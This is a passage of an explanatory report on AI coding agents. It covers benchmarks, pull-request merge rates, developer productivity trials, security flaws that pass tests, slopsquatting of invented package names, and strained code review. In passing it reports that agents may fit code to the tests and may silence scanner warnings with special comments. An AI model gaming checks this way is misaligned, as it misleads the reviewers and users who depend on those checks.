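| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, according to Anthropic's launch comparison, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At its maximum effort setting, the model cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the cheaper setting below it.

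In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 95.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 50 points above its FrontierCode score. That difference doesn't measure how many passing patches a maintainer would reject, because the FrontierCode tasks are also harder and their instructions less complete. A FrontierCode task can score zero because of a failed test or a design fault, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

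Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents, although its benchmark makes the whole field look less advanced than older benchmarks do.

The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply when they merge code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found faults in the merged code. METR's maintainers likewise rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted.

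### Pull requests on GitHub

Both of those studies rely on hypothetical decisions, while GitHub records real ones. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents. The table covers agent pull requests up to June 2025 in projects with more than 500 stars, and a sample of human pull requests from the same projects. The last column leaves out pull requests that were neither merged nor rejected.

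| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

Every agent had a smaller share of its pull requests merged than people did, whether the share is of all pull requests or only of those already decided. Copilot moves ahead of Devin when only decided pull requests are counted, because nearly a third of Copilot's had no outcome yet. The figures for Claude Code and Cursor come from only 101 and 144 pull requests, respectively.

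Other filters change the rates even more. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), Copilot's rate is 68.0%, because the study includes only closed pull requests that received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports averages across task types of 45% for Copilot and 83% for Codex.

Pooled rates have a different weakness, because one tool can dominate them. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the current version of the collection, which has 932,791 pull requests, but most studies use a subset of 33,596 from better-known projects. Codex accounts for 21,799 of these, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the subset mostly describes Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) includes Codex and finds that maintainers merged 61%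 of 11,048 closed pull requests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excludes Codex, considers only bug fixes, and finds that maintainers rejected 46% of 3,225.

Merge rates also vary with the type of work. Maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of those by people. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but 8% of the human ones, which raises Codex's overall rate.

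Merge rates also depend on how people use each tool. Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it a problem report, so its failures are public. If users of another tool check the work first and discard the bad attempts, those attempts don't count towards its merge rate. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports a comparison that removes some of these differences, between pull requests made with Claude Code and human ones by the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged the Claude Code ones less often, though the developers may have given the agent different kinds of work from what they did themselves.

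A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code, since a correct patch can be rejected as a duplicate. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a study that examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most of the rejections involved reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates of other work, or failing builds and tests.

A merged pull request may not have been carefully inspected. In the 2025 data, 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones had no explicit review. Projects that merged a Codex pull request typically did so within 18 minutes, compared with almost four hours for a human one. All the AIDev data end by August 2025, so these rates describe models that companies have since replaced several times.

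### From more code to more releases

Even if projects merge a stable share of an agent's work, the number of releases may grow more slowly than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted one of three kinds of tool between 2022 and 2025. The three kinds were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer, like Claude Code on a laptop; and agents that complete a task on their own, like the remote version of Codex.

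The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They avoided matches from the same year because a developer who seems not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks. As a check, they applied the same method to developers who adopted two tools unrelated to AI, and found very small effects.

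| What the study counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. When agents that work alongside a developer are counted separately, the increases are 741% for lines of code, 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases.

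These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a small contributor counts as much as a large one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but total commits grow by only 11%. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained the most. With agents working alongside them, they made 217% more commits, compared with 62% for the most active quarter.

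The release figure comes from a smaller group. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. Some of the fall from 180% to 30% may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups. The figure also excludes developers who published their first release with an agent's help.

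Demirer and colleagues explain the fall with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review, combine and publish the code, and their capacity doesn't grow. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code can't replace any human effort, and higher values mean that it replaces effort more easily. With equal weights, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

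```
output = (0.5 * code^(-3) + 0.5 * effort^(-3))^(-1/3)
```

In the model, code, effort and output all start at 1. Doubling both code and effort doubles output. If effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, tripling it raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises output by only 26%. The model applies this limit at every stage from code to release, so even a very large increase in code can have only a small effect on releases.

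The researchers estimated the elasticity from the same pattern it is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence for the weak link. Another possible explanation, compatible with the weak link, is that much of the extra code is worth little. Lines of code grew far more than commits, and agents tend to duplicate code, which would add lines without adding any function.

The results also seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that projects adopting Cursor had almost no lasting increase in commits. But that study counted commits within each project, while Demirer and colleagues counted each developer's commits across all projects. A developer who spreads the extra work over several new projects may add little to any one of them. Many of the tools in the later study were also newer.

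To see whether people used the additional software, Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores but little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable without public downloads.

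### Trials that measure developers' time

A developer who publishes no more software than before may still finish the same work sooner. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

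In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and tools are so old. The developers also already knew their code very well, so AI had little to add.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

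The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants kept certain tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people further. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

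METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that removed the choice of tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the benefit of using an agent.

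### Separating the loop from the model

These studies measure whole tools, and none compares a loop with one-shot generation using the same model and user. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed no one-shot patches. On GitHub, the model, the harness and the people all differ between agents. METR's time trials either allowed AI tools of every kind or banned them all.

In the closest comparison, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose 36% with autocomplete, which has no loop, and 109% with agents working alongside the developer. But the autocomplete users adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so the difference includes three years of improvement in the models. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a good part of the effect comes from the model.

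A direct test would have one model write patches for the same tasks with and without the loop, then ask maintainers to judge them without knowing which method produced each patch. Suppose the loop raised the share of patches that pass the tests from 50% to 60%, and maintainers merged 40% of the passing patches in both cases. The share of all patches merged would rise from 20% to 24%, a gain of four percentage points rather than ten, though both shares would grow by a fifth. The gain in merged patches would be smaller if the extra passes came from fitting code to the tests, and larger if the agent also used the additional steps to tidy its work.

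Such a test should also let the agent revise its patch after the review, because a maintainer's comments can point out faults that no test covers. When Li and colleagues described the current AIDev collection, not all coding agents could respond to review comments.

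## Security flaws and failures in code nobody has read

A maintainer who reads a patch may notice a security flaw that every test has missed. Most tests check that permitted uses of a program work, while a security flaw lets somebody do something the program should forbid. Suppose the website from the earlier examples stores each export under a number, and an agent writes the function that returns one:

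```python
def download_export(user, export_id):
    return exports[export_id]
```

Code can pass its tests and still let one user download another's data. Suppose one test logs in as Alice, creates export 412 and downloads it, and another requests an export that doesn't exist and checks for an error. Both pass, but the download function never checks who owns the export, so Bob can log in, request number 412 and receive Alice's data. Only a test that logs in as Bob, requests Alice's export and checks for a refusal would expose the flaw, and a developer who thought of that test would probably have asked the coding tool for the ownership check too.

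Users soon notice an ordinary bug such as missing search results. They may never notice a security flaw, because triggering it often takes an input that no ordinary user would send, and an attacker who finds that input has no reason to report it.

A security flaw can be as small as two lines in the wrong order. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes a real example in the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. When a program built an array from its own elements, the compiled code stored the new length before copying the data. Checks against that length then passed when they should have failed, so the program could write past the end of the array. The fix copies the data first, but every functional test in the project would still pass if somebody swapped the two lines back.

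### Code that works and code that is also secure

"Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often agents' solutions work and how often they are also secure. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects in which a developer wrote a feature with a security flaw that was later fixed.

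To make a task, the researchers went back to the version just before the fix. They had an agent remove the feature's code and write a request for the feature that doesn't mention the flaw. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. The researchers kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
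|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the fix | Pass | Pass |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks but was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. This happened even though the agents could take up to 200 steps, run their code and revise it, and their prompts included a general reminder about security.

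In one task, an agent had to write the Django function that checks a password. The secure version takes about the same time even when there is no usable password to check, but the agent's version returned immediately in that case. An attacker could measure response times to find out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the function's return value would not detect this flaw.

The 11.8% doesn't apply to ordinary code, because every task involves a feature that a human developer first wrote insecurely. Those first versions would score zero for security, so the benchmark can't show that agents write less secure code than people.

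Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs commercial agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. It excludes tasks whose security tests are too strict, leaving about 179. The table combines the February to May results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) with the September results that Haynes reports.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working patches |
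|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The share of working patches that were secure roughly tripled from Claude Sonnet 4 to the newest models, but 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches still had the security flaw.

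The ranking of the top models depends on how Endor Labs treats memorised answers. It gives no credit when it concludes, partly by using a language model, that a model memorised the published fix. When those answers count, Opus 5 leads on security with 46.4%, against 41.3% for Fable 5.1, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). Scores also depend on the agent. The older Fable 5 scored 29% on security in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, where frequent timeouts lowered its score, according to *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026).

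Endor Labs benefits commercially from low security scores, but academic researchers have found a similar gap. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4 in OpenCode wrote working code for 93.0% of the SusVibes tasks, but its code was both working and secure for 28.5% of them.

### Which flaws agents leave in

SusVibes covers only Python, while *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. An agent has to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. The security tests carry out real attacks on the running program.

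Six frontier models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of the tasks. The models' success rates depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array | 34.3% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
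| Injection, where the program runs an attacker's input as code | 23.9% |
| Missing or faulty access control | 18.3% |
| Requests that an attacker redirects to internal systems | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents avoid flaws that careful coding prevents, for example by checking an array's length. Agents do worse when the right behaviour depends on an unstated policy, such as who may see which data. The missing ownership check in the export example is a flaw of this kind.

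Some of the lowest scores may reflect the tasks as well as the models. If the instructions don't say which data to withhold, a careful person might also fail to withhold it. Wu and colleagues did not test human developers on the tasks. They also deliberately chose many of the harder vulnerabilities, so the 25.1%, like SusVibes' 11.8%, is not a rate for ordinary code.

Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Most of these models could evidently avoid many security flaws but didn't unless asked. In SusVibes, naming the exact type of flaw raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score only from 11.8% to 15.1%, but that model was much older and had already been given a general reminder about security.

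### What the loop contributes to security

In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to rewrite a Java class that imports archives of data files. It compiled the code, wrote its own checks, fixed a fault with corrupt archives, and expanded its checks from 27 to 33. The class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read uploaded files with a tool that, by default, creates any kind of object a file specifies, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Kimi K3's testing and revision had made the class more reliable for honest users but had not removed this flaw.

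Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and produced secure solutions to the most tasks, while three models that took about twice as many steps produced fewer. Within each model, secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. These comparisons don't establish how extra steps affect security, because a model may take more steps when a task is hard.

A small experiment in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. It used 28 tasks from BaxBench, each of which involves writing the server side of a web application that is then tested with attacks. Direct calls to the model produced 17 applications that worked and resisted every attack, and an agent produced 16, with both using the same web framework and neither reminded about security. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit from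 the loop.

These scores are also much higher than those on SusVibes. Of the 26 working applications from direct calls, 17 (65%) resisted every attack, so it is not inevitable that most working code has a security flaw.

A loop can also make security worse by bringing insecure code into the model's context. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), using 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair require the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project is secure in one task and insecure in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built and resisted a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points.

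The effect was much smaller when the existing code belonged to separate applications that the agent didn't need to read. In that experiment, insecure applications lowered the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no other applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

If `download_export` lacks an ownership check, an agent that later writes `download_invoice` may copy the omission, which is another way flaws accumulate over repeated rounds of changes. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases.

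### Veracode's 56%

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for security flaws, reports much less progress than Endor Labs. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. For this edition, Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks covering four programming languages and four types of flaw.

The average conceals very different results for the four types. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, lists them:

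| Type of flaw | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% |
| Injection of commands into a database query | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records | 12% |

With a different mix of tasks, the average could be far above or below 56% without any change in the models.

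The average may also be slow to show improvement because it covers more than 100 models in four rounds of testing, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). If 90 older models averaged 55% and 11 new ones averaged 66%, the overall figure would still be only 56%. The new models actually averaged at most 60%, since six of them scored between 50% and 53% and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

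Veracode gave its models no advice about security, according to Trent, while Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows how much such an instruction can change the result. Veracode also published its report in July, before Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its figures are good evidence that many models still write insecure code by default, but weaker evidence of how the best current agents do when users ask for security.

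### Comparisons with people and real projects

None of these benchmarks measures human developers on the same tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison, covering 787,562 functions from open-source projects. Three AI assistants rewrote each function from its description, and automatic scanners examined the human and AI versions. The AI code had more security warnings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but in C the human code had more high-severity warnings about memory errors.

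The assistants used older models and wrote each function in one answer. Their functions were about half as long as the human ones, partly because they left out things like error handling and input checks. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.8's code triggered security warnings on about a third of 600 tasks chosen because they tend to cause problems. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared AI code that projects had accepted with similar human code, and also found that the difference in security depended on the programming language.

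Studies of pull requests report much lower rates of security flaws than the benchmarks do. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanner on 675 pull requests and found that 15.4% introduced at least one warning. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI pull requests that drew no comments or discussion, and found that 98.5% didn't change the project's total number of vulnerabilities. However, a pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no change. Scanners look for known patterns, so they would probably not flag a missing ownership check, which leaves no suspicious line in the code.

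The benchmark and pull-request figures are consistent, because most changes involve no security decision. Suppose one in 20 of a team's changes affects code where a serious flaw is possible, and 57% of the agent's working patches to that code contain one, which was the rate for Fable 5.1 on Endor Labs' tasks. About 3% of all the team's changes would then add a serious flaw, or about three a week if it merges 100 changes a week.

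### Invented package names

Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker collects these invented names, registers one, uploads malicious code under it and waits for somebody to install it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned didn't exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of its answers contained at least one invented name. An earlier study of models from 2024 found average rates of nonexistent packages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, in line with the commercial models.

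These figures come from the November version of the study, which checked every name against the live registries. Earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few attackers seem to have registered invented names, though. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months, and at least one of those contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

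Churilov tested the models without tools, so the rates don't show how often an agent would install an invented package. If the package doesn't exist, the installation fails and the error message prompts the agent to look for another. But if an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error. Malicious code in the package can run during installation, before the agent runs any tests.

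### How much code goes unread

Good data on unreviewed code are scarce. In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software. The survey found that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production, the version customers use, before engineers fully understand it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

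The 35% figure is an estimate by managers. Someone can read a change and approve it without fully understanding it, so the figure doesn't mean that nobody read that code. Engineers don't always fully understand code written by colleagues either, and the reported results include no matching figure for it. On GitHub in 2025, human pull requests went without an explicit review more often than agents' pull requests did.

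In the same survey, 81% of the leaders said their organisation had had at least one production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The respondents decided what counted as linked. The figure doesn't show whether AI made failures more common. A large company has many incidents and uses AI for much of its code, so some incidents will involve AI-written code even if it is no less reliable than human code.

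Larger surveys mostly measure use. Sun and colleagues cite a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. That gives a rough idea of how much code there is to read, but doesn't measure what share of it people read.

The cost of reviewing code helps explain why people skip it. Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' tasks cost $672. Haynes estimates that reviewing the 156 working patches it produced would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour each at $100 an hour. A team can't save money by reviewing only the insecure patches, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

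### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of outages in the United States grounded flights, delayed emails and stopped bank transactions. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages, and the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, to badly implemented security patches. AI models had found flaws, and technology teams were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the agency had told Congress the same thing.

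Google's threat researchers counted about 5,000 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and more than 10,700 in August, according to Trent. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

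In this account, AI found the flaws, but it is unclear who wrote the patches. A person may have written the change that caused an outage, or an agent may have written it and a person approved it without checking what else it affected. Journalists could blame AI in either case, but only the second would be evidence about unread AI-written code. Even then, the rush might be the cause, since a person working to the same deadline could have made the same mistake.

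Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if a company published which change failed, who or what wrote it, and which checks it went through. When Forlini wrote on 18 November, neither politicians nor the companies had clearly explained what happened.

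## How code is checked when there is too much to read

Agents write code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The firm did not cap what engineers could spend on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

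| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer doubled in the tenth month, but AI may not explain all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all the developers at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

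The firm also had more developers by then, and its total pull requests tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

### What a revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at this firm, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because engineers would probably have undone more changes if agents had started breaking the product often.

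Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same, total harm can rise as the number of changes grows. If a firm reverts 2% of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000, its monthly reverts rise from 20 to 60, and its users run into three times as many bad changes.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to one change and decide to undo it. Engineers often write a fix instead. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no bug records, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. The revert rate also wouldn't reflect undiscovered security flaws, like the missing ownership check in `download_export`, or clutter that only slows down later work.

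The rate may have held steady because automated review caught the faults that the lost human reviews would have caught, or because the quick approvals never caught many. It therefore doesn't show that the lost reviews were useless.

### People reading diffs

A human reviewer sees the diff and its description, and may know things about the project that nobody has written down. Careful reading catches faults that tests miss. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. But those maintainers had agreed to take part in a study and didn't have a growing queue of other people's changes to review.

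*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Of those asked how reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. But 47% said they more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Developers were also more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee described getting the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that."

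Even experienced reviewers can miss a fault outside the lines they are reviewing. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved a problem in an email product. The team merged it before noticing that it would have disrupted how almost everyone views their mail.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

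Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But better code from the agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers didn't measure the code's quality.

People may also be reading human-written code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, both for pull requests with traces of AI use and for those without, though some of those without may still contain AI-written code.

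### Review by a second model

A review tool gives a model the diff, often with access to the rest of the repository, and asks it to find faults. The model can read every change, but it reports some faults that aren't there. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

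How often a reviewing model rejects correct changes matters because most changes are correct. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes are faulty and the model catches nearly all of them. If it rejects 2% of the correct changes, it raises about two false alarms, but at 59% it raises about 53, and only about one warning in six or seven is real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements. In a loop that continues until the reviewing model approves the change, a false alarm can lead an agent to break working code.

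In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how developers responded to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% led to discussion. Of the comments about how the program behaves, rather than how easy it is to maintain, they rejected 35.8% as invalid.

The study covers only comments that got a reply, about 9% of those the tool made in these projects. A developer who agrees may fix the code without replying, so the true rejection rate could be much lower. The data end in September 2025.

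Other measures can make review tools look better than they are. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a company where 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved. The paper notes that closing a comment, or even applying the suggested edit, doesn't show that the fault is gone.

A reviewing model can also miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. If both treat any logged-in user as allowed to download any export, the review won't flag the missing ownership check. Two reviewers who each find 40% of faults would together find 64% if their misses were independent, but only 40% if they always found the same ones.

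*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, but that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found. The gain may therefore have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also weak evidence about code, because only ten of the pieces were code and Song couldn't verify all the records.

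In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers said AI review improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it made them faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. People with longer queues may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down. The strategy developers rated most helpful was having code authors run an AI review and deal with its comments before asking a colleague to look.

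### Static analysis inside the loop

Static analysis examines code without running it. Linters and security scanners work this way, mostly by looking for known patterns. For example, a scanner could flag this line because a user's text becomes part of a database command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM exports WHERE id = " + export_id
```

The harness can run the scanner after each edit and return any new warnings to the model, just as it returns test failures. The agent can then fix the line before a person sees it. Scanners take little compute and cover code that no test reaches, but they would probably not flag `download_export`.

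Agents are good at clearing such warnings, as in Trivedi and Schmitt's cleanup. But an agent may be able to silence a warning with a special comment, so the harness should check for such comments too.

CodeRabbit feeds the output of more than 25 linters and security tools into its reviews. Lin and colleagues didn't compare reviews with and without these tools, so their study can't show how much static analysis adds.

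### Property-based and mutation testing

An ordinary test checks one input that its writer thought of. Property-based testing instead states a rule that should hold for every input and tries it on many random ones. For the page-count function, the rule is that the pages must have room for all the items and the last page must not be empty:

```python
for _ in range(100):
    n, size = random.randint(0, 1000), 10
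    p = page_count(n, size)
    assert (p - 1) * size < n <= p * size
```

The wrong formula `n // size + 1` breaks this rule whenever the number of items is a multiple of ten, and a run of 100 random tests would miss that only about once in 40,000 runs. Random inputs are much less likely to find a fault that affects a single value. If the function failed only for 512 items, about nine runs in ten would miss it.

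Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests. If they still pass, they can't detect that change. In the page-count example, the tool might replace the correct formula with `n // size + 1`. The 25-item test would still pass, so it isn't enough on its own.

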